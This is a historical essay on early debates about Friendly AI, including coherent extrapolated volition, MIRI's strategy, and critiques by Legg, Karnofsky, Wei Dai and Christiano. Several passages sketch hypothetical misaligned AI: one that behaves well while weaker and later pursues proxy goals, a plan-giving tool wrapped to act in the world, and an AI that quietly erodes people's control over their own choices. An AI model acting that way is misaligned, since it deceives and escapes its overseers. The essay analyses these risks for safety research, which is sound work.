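A smaller theory is easier to finish before an unknown deadline. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is an attempt to shrink the part of the theory that concerns what an AI should value.

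Yudkowsky divided the work on Friendly AI into three tasks. One was to keep an AI's goal fixed while the AI rewrites itself, which he thought relatively straightforward in theory. The hardest was to find a way of defining goals that does not automatically wipe out humanity. For example, an AI that wants people to press its reward button may end up filling the solar system with ever larger records of reward. The remaining task was to choose something nice for the AI to do, which he placed between the other two in difficulty. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for that task only.

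The proposal starts from the difference between what people decide and what they want. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terminology, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Fred lacks only one fact here, but in other cases knowing one more fact isn't enough to identify a person's volition. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but tells himself he is protecting other people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky would say that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

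CEV does this for everyone at once. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought better, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agree and leave options open where it could not predict what people would decide. A wish would count for less if it was unpredictable, contradictory, or hardly understandable to the person as they are today. A faint, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

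The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

Yudkowsky revised these rules two days after writing them. He had come to think that if the AI had to compromise between people's wishes from the start, those compromises might be very hard to undo later. He complained that for three years, everything he wrote had been out of date by the time he published it, which suggests the theory was not close to complete.

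CEV reduces the amount of philosophy that must be settled in advance because it is only a starting procedure, or "initial dynamic". It uses humanity's extrapolated wishes to work out what people would want in its place. That might be a constitution, a different kind of AI, or nothing, in which case the system shuts itself down. The programmers should try to get the procedure perfect, but some mistakes are tolerable as long as it works well enough to find and fix them.

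This leaves the AI to work out nearly all of ethics, including whether chimpanzees should be citizens and when a majority may overrule a minority. Yudkowsky would not even write in a bill of rights. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated volition would add one, but thought that if he drew up ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He had in mind that a programmer in 1800 who made the morals of the day permanent would have made their errors permanent too. Bostrom later called the general approach indirect normativity.

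The task before the deadline therefore changes from finishing moral philosophy to defining what it means for a person to want something on reflection, precisely enough for a machine to work out what that person would want.

### What people still had to get right

Specifying a starting procedure for extrapolating people's wishes is a smaller job than settling ethics, but not obviously a quick one. Yudkowsky described the step from Fred's brain to Fred's volition as "something complicated", and most of the missing theory concerns that step. He wanted the procedure to be well defined in an engineering sense and good enough to answer extremely complex questions. An AI using it also had to recognize when it could not answer. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

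Mistakes in the definition would become part of the AI's goals. In June 2004, in a mailing-list discussion titled *Collective Volition* (an earlier name for CEV), a reader suggested that the AI would merely consult humanity's volition as data. Yudkowsky (2004) replied that the AI "defines itself as an approximation to collective volition." An AI with the wrong idea of volition could not fall back on a separate goal of helping people.

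When the programmers could not avoid a choice, Yudkowsky's rule was to prefer the option that later people could undo. He applied it to the question of whether an AI should combine everyone's wishes or serve each person separately. He chose to combine them, because humanity could still decide later to give everyone a private universe. If the AI started by serving each person separately, no individual's wishes could change the rules for everybody, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. A libertarian correspondent was uneasy about letting a majority coerce anyone. Yudkowsky answered that if libertarianism was correct then his design was wrong, but he was not sure it was correct, so he wanted to leave the question open.

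The rule does not cover everything. Yudkowsky considered a case in which only 20% of people care about being nice, even after extrapolation. The other 80% might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, or might rewrite the procedure to exclude the 20%. He called this "a real possibility". The minority could not undo such a vote. Whether a combined procedure is the safer start therefore depends on how people would turn out, which nobody knew. Another problem was that an AI that models people in enough detail to predict their wishes might create new, conscious people inside the model. If the programmers forbid that, they may bias the result. Yudkowsky asked readers to raise this problem with him again in a year.

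One safeguard was a person Yudkowsky called the Last Judge, who would see what the AI was going to do before it acted and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, the programmers could try a different procedure, but Yudkowsky allowed them only about three tries, because he thought they should be able to stop the AI but not steer the outcome. Choosing one of three outcomes gives the chooser about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3), while choosing one of sixteen gives 4 bits, and with enough tries the programmers would simply be picking the future they like.

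Using the Last Judge requires much of the philosophy that CEV was meant to postpone. Yudkowsky expected any good future to contain something that would horrify people today, just as even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. The judge therefore can't just reject whatever seems horrifying, and needs some of the moral knowledge that the AI was supposed to supply to distinguish moral progress from catastrophe. Yudkowsky saw this difficulty. He hoped to learn from the finished theory what kind of check was necessary, and wrote that the matter deserved its own essay.

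Yudkowsky did not want people to spend time arguing about which future CEV would choose. He compared this to planning the party after a revolution not yet won, and he charged people to have these arguments on his mailing list, from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for a pass lasting until the Singularity. He wrote that anyone tempted should remember that a badly designed AI was on course to destroy the world, "with an unknown deadline and Moore's Law ticking." The institute was therefore already using the word "deadline" nine years before Muehlhauser's post credited Bostrom with the phrase "philosophy with a deadline." But Yudkowsky used it to get people to stop debating moral philosophy and work on the technical side.

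### The argument for starting early

Yudkowsky (2006) made the case to a wider audience in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He circulated a draft dated 31 August 2006, and the chapter appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press.

Yudkowsky's argument begins with the point that few people would press a button they knew would cause a global catastrophe, but they might press one they wrongly believed to be safe. He thought this kind of mistake was especially likely with AI because people predict what a machine will do by imagining themselves in its place. He cited an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, whose subjects heard stories about a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth and still pictured it as something like a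 person. Possible minds vary far more than human ones do, so imagining oneself in a machine's place produces confident predictions with little basis.

Yudkowsky next argued that people can reliably predict only machines they understand. No general method can work out what an arbitrary program will do, yet engineers make chips that multiply correctly, because they choose designs they can analyse. Likewise, people need to build one particular AI whose good effects they have sound reasons to expect, and can do so without knowing whether AIs in general will be friendly. He feared that researchers would instead pile up working algorithms without deeply understanding how the whole system worked, and would believe on vague grounds that it would be friendly. He did not think ignorance was deadly as long as researchers knew they were ignorant. Modern training methods fit his description of building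 working systems without deep understanding fairly well, though many of the people who use them worry about the result.

An attempt at Friendly AI can fail in two ways. In a technical failure, the AI does not work the way its makers think it does. In a philosophical failure, the makers build the wrong thing, so nobody would benefit even if it worked perfectly.

Yudkowsky's example of a philosophical failure is an AI that its programmers design to bring about communism because they sincerely expect communism to make people happier. This expectation is a factual claim, and a capable AI could discover that it is false. But the programmers have made communism the goal rather than a means to happiness, so the AI would still pursue it. Yudkowsky contrasts them with programmers who believe that the Sun goes round the Earth. If those programmers understand how to reason from evidence, their AI can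 correct their astronomy.

Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with Hibbard's proposal to reward AIs for human happiness, and with a story about the US Army that he warned might be apocryphal. In the story, researchers trained a neural network to pick out camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. It then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. An AI that learned to value smiling faces might likewise behave well while people were more powerful than it was, and later cover the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. Hibbard replied that the comparison does not hold for reinforcement learning in general, in which a system keeps learning from reward as it acts.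 That may answer the story about the tanks, but learning from reward does not remove the larger worry that tests on a weak AI may not predict how a strong one will behave.

Yudkowsky admitted that the line between the two kinds of failure is thin. In theory, people should say what they want and then work out how to get it, but he thought that in practice knowing what one wants often takes deep technical understanding. He attributed the communist AI to a lack of technical knowledge. So although he supported the content claim, the philosophy he had in mind was not something philosophers could finish alone and hand to engineers.

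The chapter then discusses speed, using an analogy from nuclear physics. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite, layer by layer. Fermi calculated that the average number of further fissions caused by each fission would reach one between the 56th and 57th layers, and that beyond that point the reaction would sustain itself. Yudkowsky applied the same arithmetic to an AI that improves itself. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more, a single one sets off about 1,700 in all before the process dies out. If each leads to 1.0006 more, the expected total has no limit. Researchers making steady progress might therefore still see a sudden leap.

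This shows that a leap is possible, but the arithmetic holds only if the ratio stays the same. An AI may find the easy improvements first, and the ratio would then drop below one again. In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how sudden the rise would be. Yudkowsky thought large leaps were probable, but he also assumed them as a precaution, as he had in 2001, and declined to give a narrow range of estimates.

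Yudkowsky concluded that people had to start early and finish before AGI existed. The first claim is much easier to defend. He expected the foundations of Friendly AI to take years, and thought that past technological revolutions had usually given people little warning. If the work takes ten years, people will finish in time only if AGI is more than ten years away when they begin. Waiting can only lower their chances, and not knowing the date is no reason to wait. When people told him there was no need to worry about Friendly AI because there was no AI yet, he called the attitude misguided or downright suicidal. He thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but nobody would get around to solving it in time than that it was beyond human ability.

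This does not establish how much effort to spend or whether early work will be useful. Part of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* had become obsolete in two days, and researchers might learn more in a year with a working system than in ten years without one. The claim that people must finish the theory first also depends on the leap, or on some other reason why they could not correct an AI later. Yudkowsky accepted that in a field where slow progress was the cautious assumption, he would want plans that would still work if progress was slow. He did not ask for that here, although a plan that spends the years before AGI on theory and makes no use of the years after it is also risky.

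### Legg's objection

Yudkowsky set a demanding standard for a finished theory. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Samantha Atkins asked whether anyone could ever be 100% certain that an AI would not destroy humanity. He answered that he was not asking for certainty. He wanted a precise statement of what Friendliness is and a mathematical proof, probably done with a computer's help, that the AI has this property when it starts, assuming the chips work properly. He also wanted a formal account of how the AI decides whether to modify itself, including what it must prove before each change. He could imagine surviving an attempt that met this standard, "but not anything short of that."

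A proof like this is only as good as its definitions and assumptions. Wei Dai, who had argued against the institute's plan since 2004, made this point with an example from cryptography in the discussion of his 2025 post *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI*. Some systems with published security proofs turned out years later to be insecure because a proof had made a wrong assumption about what an attacker could do, even though everyone in the field had a reason to look for flaws. He thought a small team working quickly and in secret would do worse on a much harder problem. Another participant replied that experts can still build systems that are probably quite secure, under stated conditions. That is true of cryptography, where people broadly agree on what a secure system should do, but no proof could show that Yudkowsky had defined Friendliness correctly.

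In a comment on the 2008 post, Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, questioned whether any team would have time to meet this standard. He understood Yudkowsky to want an extremely robust solution to Friendliness before anyone built a powerful AGI, and thought this risky for two reasons. First, people who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. Second, solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that insisted on solving Friendliness beforehand was unlikely to build AGI first. Legg later added that the institute was one small group among many, working on a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, and that its work was unlikely to affect the future if another group built AGI first.

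Vladimir Nesov, a regular commenter, replied that finishing sooner is pointless unless the plan leads to a good outcome. In his view, a team that leaves out Friendliness to save time is "just working for destruction". Yudkowsky added that engineers cannot attach Friendliness to an AGI as a separate part, so a theory of Friendly AI is already a theory of how to build an AGI. He also thought researchers had to forget their rivals and how little time they had to see what the problem required, since a shortage of time ("Don't have enough time? Too bad.") would not make it easier.

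Nesov's reply is right about what a team should do with its own AGI. If leaving out the theory leads to disaster, being in a hurry is no reason to leave it out. But Legg was predicting that somebody else would build an unsafe AGI first, not claiming that this would be fine, and the reply does nothing to make that outcome less likely. Legg's prediction also doesn't count against the claim that the theory must come first, since people can be required to do something and still fail to do it in time. Another commenter remarked that if both men were right, "then we're all doomed."

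Legg wanted to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, whoever built it, because the first one was likely to be the one that mattered. Most of the AI researchers he talked to thought the idea of AGI safety was nuts, even some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades, so he preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would.

Nesov did not think safety came in such degrees. He compared the problem to guessing a 150-bit key when one knows the first 100 bits. Learning ten more bits at the last minute makes a correct guess about a thousand times likelier, but the chance is still only about one in a trillion, so those bits are useless without the other 40. He agreed that people facing near-certain doom should use a plan with a known 1% chance of success, but he thought they would rarely know a plan's chances without understanding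 the problem well enough to do much better.

The comparison works only if an almost-safe AI is as bad as an unsafe one, and Legg disputed that. A key that is almost right still fails to open the lock, but an AI with slightly wrong goals might either kill everyone or make mistakes that people notice and correct. Which of these happens depends largely on how fast it becomes too powerful to stop. A later commenter expected developers to build a series of AIs, each somewhat more intelligent than the last, and to "stub our toe many times" before anyone could do fatal damage. Developers have since released a long series of gradually stronger AI systems, which gives them the chance to learn from their mistakes, as Legg's approach requires. It is unclear whether they will still have that chance once AI does most of the work of improving AI.

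Legg's point about working without a design has held up better than the replies to it. Yudkowsky had already written in the 2006 chapter that people often need technical understanding to know what they want, and Nesov agreed that thinking about how to build an AGI might teach a team something about Friendliness. DeepMind later took a very different technical approach from the institute's. Ben Goertzel and others pointed out in the comments that theorists who do not finish first can still help whoever does. They can do so only if that team is willing to wait and the theory fits the machine it has built.

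A commenter called Yvain asked how much research on Friendliness a team should do before it can expect a better result from going full speed ahead than from more research. Yudkowsky gave no figure. He argued that careless rivals were less of a threat than they seemed, because people who knew enough to build an AGI would probably see the danger and stop, as he had. He said he had stopped less than four months after finishing a paper on the design of general intelligence. He admitted that he was generalizing from one case, and called this hope the last thread on which humanity's fate hung. A later commenter found it less comforting, arguing that some very intelligent people, such as oil executives, seem willing to take large risks with other people's lives, and that a researcher who does see the danger may work for an institution that wants to carry on.

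## 2009 to 2013: whether the Singularity Institute could finish in time

The Singularity Institute's writers argued that people needed a complete theory of Friendly AI before anyone built AGI. Around 2010 the institute saw almost nobody else working on one, and it was too small to do the work alone. Its writers therefore used the argument to appeal to donors and academics for help, and began to list the problems the theory had to solve. Outsiders could then ask whether the institute could solve them in time, and whether they were the right problems.

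### The appeal and the list of problems

In their 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues gave no date for AGI and admitted that nobody could be confident it would arrive within a few decades. They still argued for starting, because of the familiar concern that an intelligence explosion might move faster than work on safety. They expected the risk to become easier to study as advanced AI came closer, which could favor waiting, so they proposed to concentrate on work whose benefits compound over time. The institute planned to start research programs and hoped others would join.

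They proposed four programs: AI designs that keep their goals while changing their own code, emulations of human brains, models of how AI might develop, and better institutions, including ways to avoid an arms race. Little of this is philosophy apart from the discussion of values, which repeats Yudkowsky's earlier point that an AI should not be stuck with the morals of its day.

An AI might have to make a million successive changes to its code without causing a catastrophe. If each change independently had a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the AI would get through all of them only about 37% of the time. This helps explain why Yudkowsky demanded a mathematical proof.

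The institute also wanted academic readers. *The Intelligence Explosion* (Salamon and Bostrom, January 2011) outlined a chapter on the evidence for such an explosion and why it would matter. Anna Salamon worked at the institute, so this was an early collaboration between it and Bostrom. The chapter appeared the next year as *Intelligence explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012), with Muehlhauser replacing Bostrom as co-author. It ended with recommendations for raising the odds of a controlled explosion relative to an uncontrolled one. That aim is weaker than the ordering claim, since a partial theory could improve the odds.

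Muehlhauser and Helm, writing in the same academic volume, tried to show how hard it is to specify what people want. They imagined giving one moral theory after another to a superintelligence that would follow it literally, like their genie. If its goal was to maximize pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that each repeat a single experience. If its goal was to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground. They conceded that they could not show that every moral theory would fail this way, and turned to psychology for firmer evidence. In one experiment, men chose the more attractive of two women from photographs, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Few noticed the switch, and some said they had liked the woman's smile, although the woman they had picked looked solemn. If people are this bad at knowing why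 they prefer something, programmers cannot find out what humanity values just by asking.

Muehlhauser and Helm recommended working out what people would want under better conditions, as CEV does. They left open which procedure to use, whose values to include, whether those values would converge, and how much harm a small error would do. They wanted neuroscientists, economists and AI researchers to work on this alongside philosophers. For example, the brain seems to have several systems for valuing options, and the deliberate one may be more consistent than the rest, so researchers might be able to extract a person's values from it. This makes working out what people would want look less like a job for philosophers alone. But somebody would still have to justify trusting the deliberate system over the others, which brain scans can't do.

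Muehlhauser's post *So You Want to Save the World* has the longest list, with 29 questions. Ten are about the design of a safe AI, seven are about its goals, and twelve are about strategy. One design question is how an AI should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to check. Another is what happens to its goals when it adopts a new picture of the world that no longer includes the things it valued. The questions about goals include how to compare outcomes in an infinite universe. If decision theory and the theory of evidence count as philosophy, about two-thirds of the seventeen questions on design and goals are philosophical.

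Muehlhauser asked which of these questions an AI could solve instead of people, and admitted that people might not settle questions of value in time. In that case, he suggested, they might need a theory of how to act while uncertain about morality. Such a theory would help a team that had not finished its moral philosophy by the deadline, but the team would still have to finish the theory by then.

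He told most readers that the best way to save the world was to give money to the institute or to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. He was less sure how the institute should use the time. He thought it might learn more in ten years if it spent the first seven raising money and teaching people to reason better, and then hired more and better researchers. He conceded that most of the design work would speed up dangerous AI more than Friendly AI, but he thought researchers had to do it anyway because nobody could build a Friendly AI without it.

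### What donors had to believe

The institute convinced some wealthy people. *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014) names the investor Peter Thiel as its largest donor and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype, as its third-largest. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was harder to persuade. GiveWell (2010) published his early view that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors to do good.

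In May 2011 Karnofsky discussed his doubts with Tallinn by phone. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn continued the discussion by email until late June (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky thought that working on AGI safety so early was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and said that someone with a terminal disease looks for a cure even if it is not the ideal time.

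Tallinn and Karnofsky hardly disagreed about when AGI might arrive. Tallinn gave at least a 10% chance of AGI within two decades, which Karnofsky did not find unreasonable. Karnofsky cared more about what people would build first, which he expected to include many powerful specialized AIs. One of them might be a "philosopher AI" that could do only philosophy, but at a superhuman level, and it would quickly make the Singularity Institute's existing work redundant. He argued that if knowledge is useless until society can build AGI, a far better tool for producing it will almost certainly exist by the time anyone needs it.

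This is a good objection to the priority claim but not to the ordering claim, because the philosopher AI would still have to finish its work before anyone built AGI. Tallinn accepted that such a tool was possible but wanted a plausible account of how it would arrive first. AI systems have since become useful for research, as Karnofsky expected, but they are mostly general-purpose models, and their philosophy is much harder to check than their mathematics.

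Karnofsky also doubted that the first AGI would act on goals of its own. He pictured a program like a vastly better Google Maps. The user would state a goal, and the program would predict the result of each possible action, score the results by what the user wants, and display the best plan without carrying it out. Tallinn replied that anyone could connect it to a short "master" program that carried out the plans. For example, a master program would cause a disaster if it kept querying the system for what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Tallinn also expected competing owners to cut the time their systems spent waiting for human instructions.

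Karnofsky thought owners who understood the danger would not do this. He was more worried about a greedy owner who would use the plans to take over the world and have no use for a theory of Friendliness. Developers have since connected language models to tools that let them act, because customers find this useful, so Tallinn was closer to the truth about what owners would do.

Near the end, Tallinn suggested that for Karnofsky to see very little value in the institute's work, he had to believe there was a 99% chance that the first AGI would only give advice, have no side effects, and never help anyone build a different kind of AGI. Tallinn himself put the chance at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky answered that this was not exactly his position. He thought specialized AI would most likely make the institute's work redundant, but he also saw a strong possibility that everyone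 had "the whole framework wrong."

Amodei had made a similar point on the phone, after Tallinn compared safety research to defusing a bomb. Amodei said that the bomb might not exist or might look quite different from what they imagined, and that the steps people associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Tallinn's probabilities are a reason to take the danger seriously, but they do not show that the institute's research would reduce it, which a donor also had to believe.

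Karnofsky (2012) published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique, on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. He argued that the institute's claims about the importance of its work were wrong and poorly argued, and that it might even be raising the risk of a catastrophe. He also questioned whether its staff and organization suited the task. He rejected the argument that even a small chance of the institute being right justified a donation. He noted that the institute's own representatives did not rely on that argument and wanted support only if the institute had strong arguments and operated effectively.

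He had written to Tallinn earlier that he would not trust a theory of Friendliness even if he had one, because he did not think anyone could be confident enough that an AGI would stay Friendly after rewriting itself beyond recognition, however thoroughly people had checked the design. If he was right, finishing the theory first would not make it safe to build an AGI.

Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, read the critique before publication and commented that its complaints were either correct, especially about the organization's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered by the institute "in clear argumentative writing." Karnofsky quoted the comment and counted it in the institute's favor, though it was a striking admission from an organization that had been making its case for twelve years.

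Readers kept asking about the odds, and in August 2013 someone asked on LessWrong, in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, what Yudkowsky and others based that estimate on. Yudkowsky answered that nobody else seemed to be doing the work, and that it was important to begin early because much of it probably had to be done in sequence. If so, later funding cannot make up for lost years, which is a good argument for starting early. But neglect by others does not make a problem easier to solve. A reader replied that the chance of MIRI, or anyone using its work, solving Friendly AI before somebody else got AI wrong still looked very low. If donors were not supposed to multiply that low chance by the huge benefit, the reader saw no reason to give.

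### Whether safety can be added late

Karnofsky and Amodei met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser again on 27 October 2013, together with Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky described the plan as bringing together people who could "plot all the theoretical problems between here and there" and raising the money to support them. He said he had never had much hope of going to an AGI project thirty years later, when it was about to destroy the world, and giving it results that would make its AI safe, because the project would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start.

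Much of the case for finishing early depends on whether developers can add safety to a nearly complete system. If they can, researchers can keep working until late in the process and fit their results to the machine that exists. Steinhardt thought this was a matter of degree. The more technical safety research people have done, the later a project can use it. A project that builds safety in from the start needs the least technical work, but persuading it to do so takes much more outreach.

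Amodei asked whether it would already be unsafe to give a Friendly AI a vision system that Google might build within ten or twenty years, one that sees about as well as a person does but uses statistical learning that nobody fully understands from the inside. Yudkowsky was basically happy with this, as long as the system learned in a well-understood way and only described the world. He worried about the parts of an AI that choose actions, and most of all about those that change the AI itself. He thought a team that began with a safe overall design could leave many of the parts fairly unconstrained. He was much more pessimistic about a team that built a big conglomerate first and then tried to put a Friendly design on top, although he thought it might be able to salvage some of the pieces.

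They also disagreed about testing. Yudkowsky would accept that after a thousand successful trials the next was very unlikely to fail, provided it came from the same source as the earlier ones. But he argued that an AI that had done well in 10,000 simulations had not been tried even once in the real world, and that superintelligence would change conditions nobody could have varied beforehand. Steinhardt replied that a system that blindly repeated whatever had worked before would not function well enough to be a threat. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are also what worked the last million times, and "they break all the time."

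Muehlhauser guessed that the easiest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning" and specialized programs, unlike anything people would design for safety. The first half of that guess has held up well. The guess was awkward for MIRI because the institute was developing theory for a kind of machine that its competitors were unlikely to build. Muehlhauser had other reasons for the institute's turn to mathematics that year. He thought some strategic insights would come only from technical work, and he found that mathematics attracted more capable people and more academic interest than strategy did.

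### Wei Dai's argument from the record of philosophy

Wei Dai accepted more of the institute's premises than Karnofsky did, and concluded that its plan was close to hopeless. His *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* starts from Carl Shulman's expectation that a well-run small team would adopt "very high standards of proof" and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Dai doubted that a team could ever meet those standards.

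Dai argued that any design for a Friendly AI includes many philosophical assumptions, whether or not the designers notice them. Once the AI is powerful enough, many of those assumptions may become permanent. Philosophers have often made progress, but they have almost never agreed on a final answer to an important question. A team that judges itself by this record should expect some of its answers to be wrong, so it cannot have the confidence that Shulman's standard requires. Dai asked why anyone should aim for an outcome that people could already see was out of reach.

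A simple calculation illustrates how demanding the plan is. Suppose a design depends on ten independent philosophical problems, and the team has a 90% chance of getting each one right. The team then has only about a 35% chance of getting all ten right. To have a 90% chance overall, it needs about 99% on each. Real problems are not independent, and a team that reasons well about one may reason well about the rest, which would raise the 35%. Some errors might also be harmless. But 90% is very generous for questions on which experts disagree. A commenter quoted the philosopher David Chalmers on a 2009 survey of about 1,000 professional philosophers, who typically split between 50–50 and 70–30 on the major questions.

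One objection is that philosophy's record looks worse than it is, because people stop calling a problem philosophy once they have solved it. For example, physicists now study questions about matter and motion that philosophers once studied. Dai answered that the problems that left philosophy were generally those where people could check a proposed answer directly, by experiment or proof. The problems in Friendly AI did not seem to be of that kind. His reply is reasonable, but people often cannot tell in advance which problems will be checkable.

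Yudkowsky replied that some of these problems are simpler than they look. He thought philosophical questions were hard because people were confused, and that once the confusion was gone, the right answer would fit on a page or less. He believed he had already answered a few, including free will and the nature of truth. It did not worry him much that other philosophers had failed, because their ways of thinking seemed completely unlike his own. He would have been more nervous if Gary Drescher, a writer who had independently reached the same solution to free will, had then spent decades failing to solve the next problem on Yudkowsky's list.

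Dai was not reassured. A short answer can still be hard to find or to check. Whether P equals NP, a famous question about how hard computing problems are, has a yes-or-no answer but is very hard to settle. He also asked why Yudkowsky did not compare himself with the people who came up with utilitarianism or Solomonoff induction, who had good ideas but missed problems that others found later. Dai said he would not mind if MIRI merely failed and wasted its donors' money, but he was afraid that it would get the answers wrong while believing they were right. Yudkowsky's reply does little to rule that out, since a person who is confidently mistaken would give the same reply.

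In July 2013, Dai's *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* described three options. The first was for the builders to solve all the philosophical problems themselves and write the answers into the AI, which would require them to anticipate every problem it might meet until the end of the universe. The second was to have the AI consult models of human philosophers, without the builders understanding how those philosophers think. Dai feared that such an AI would need superhuman power before it could model them well enough, so nobody could test it safely, and it might cause a disaster before it became any good at philosophy. The third was to work out what philosophy is and program the AI to do it. Dai found this the most promising, mainly because so few people had tried it that there was no strong evidence that people couldn't do it.

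A commenter doubted that the last approach was distinct from the others. Philosophers reject some conclusions because they find them morally unacceptable, not because the logic is faulty, so a program that does philosophy well may already need human values. Its builders would then have to supply those values directly or take them from human minds, as in the other approaches.

Dai's standard was also unusually high. He wanted an AI that would make the best possible use of the whole universe, which he said was a different problem from making sure a particular AI does not cause a disaster. Another commenter would have been happy with an AI that made people on Earth better off and left them the option of using the rest of the universe later. Dai objected that such an AI would still need to stop people from doing terrible things in space. Even so, an AI that leaves big decisions open needs fewer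 permanent answers, so Dai's argument is weaker against it.

Dai advised making people smarter first, for example through embryo selection. He regarded this as ordinary science, which people are good at and do not have to get right on the first try. He thought MIRI was making this plan harder, because its mathematics might help others build AI sooner and leave less time for anything else. One commenter doubted this, because MIRI's research on self-modifying AI seemed more useful for keeping goals stable than for making machines intelligent. Muehlhauser's concession about design work partly supports Dai, but neither side had an estimate of how much sooner the research would lead to AI.

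### Christiano and safety by increments

Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who was working with MIRI on mathematical logic, disagreed with both Dai and Yudkowsky. In the discussion of Dai's post about the record of philosophy, he questioned whether a good outcome required anyone to solve hard philosophical problems. He asked Dai to name one such problem and argue that people had to solve it before human-level AI arrived.

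Christiano proposed building machines that pursue what people would have pursued if they had thought for longer, or machines that leave their owners in control and able to choose again later. Whether an AI basically follows people's wishes is then mostly a question of fact, though a hard one to test. He agreed that a better understanding of ethics or decision theory would help. But he argued that there are usually many ways to reach a goal, and that it would be surprising if all of them required solving the same unsolved problem.

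Dai said he could not name just one problem because each design had its own. Christiano's would require someone to say what it means to "think longer" or "remain in control" when the AI inevitably influences people's choices. Dai was not reassured to hear that the remaining questions were factual but hard to test, since finding every security hole in a program is also such a question. Christiano replied that people do not need a formal definition of control to keep it. This is true of most things people control, but they usually find out when they have lost control and can try to regain it. An AI better than they are at influencing their choices might leave them unaware that they had lost control.

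Dai and Christiano then argued about competition. Dai had assumed a fast intelligence explosion because he was addressing Yudkowsky. If AI improved slowly, he expected it to advance in spurts, each with new designs. Careful developers would have to stop and work out new safety methods for each design, while careless ones went ahead. Because AIs are easy to copy, the careful developers could lose a large share of the future after even a short delay. Dai thought only a single power able to make decisions for the whole world could prevent this. Christiano agreed that such a power would help, as it would with any dangerous technology, but thought Dai was far from showing that nothing else would work.

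Christiano proposed measuring how far apart he and Dai were by considering a policy that brings AI closer but brings serious safety work closer by even more. He would tentatively support the policy if it sped up safety work twice as much as AI, and would call it a clear win at ten times as much. He had once thought 1.1 times would be enough, until Shulman talked him out of it. He suspected Dai would reject the policy at any ratio. Someone who thinks incremental safety work succeeds reasonably often should look for a good ratio, while someone who thinks it is bound to fail gains nothing from more of it and should simply want AI to come later.

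In the comments on *Three Approaches*, another participant suggested handing the problem to AIs that were only slightly better than people. If 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety and build AGI within fifty years, then 100 to 500 such AIs, running 1,200 times as fast, should be able to do it in less than a month. Dai objected that people could check very little of what the AIs did in a month. He also expected the AIs to be better at making AI more powerful than at philosophy. The other participant proposed dividing the work into small tasks, having AIs check one another, and having people inspect random samples. That might work well for proofs, but it is less clear that it would work for judgments on which the inspectors disagree.

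A later discussion under the same post was about whether testing a weaker AI helps predict how a stronger one will behave. Dai imagined being the AI himself, working for an alien with very different values. While he was no smarter than the alien, he would play it safe and leave it in charge. If the alien then made him much smarter, he might decide that he understood its values well enough to act without asking, and be disastrously wrong. The defender of the approach answered that the previous version of an AI would be almost as clever as the new one, and could probably spot the flaw and warn people before the new version could exploit it.

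Dai said that time pressure would be basically the only reason to give such a system superhuman abilities. The other commenter partly agreed, saying that without time pressure, people should take only the safest course, which would probably mean thinking about philosophy and strategy for a very long time without help from AI.

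## 2013 and 2014: Bostrom's phrase and the argument behind it

In 2013 MIRI's critics doubted that a small group could settle enough philosophy before somebody else built AGI. Bostrom named this shortage of time "philosophy with a deadline" and used the phrase to advise able people about what to work on. His advice does not depend on whether MIRI's plan could succeed.

### Dating the phrase

Muehlhauser's post of 4 November 2013 on MIRI's blog contains the earliest known use of the phrase. He did not say where he had found Bostrom's words. *Superintelligence* came out eight months later, on 3 July 2014 in Britain and 1 September in the United States, so he probably got them from a talk, a conversation or a draft. The book's bibliography cites web pages that Bostrom consulted in July 2013, so a draft may have existed by the time of the post.

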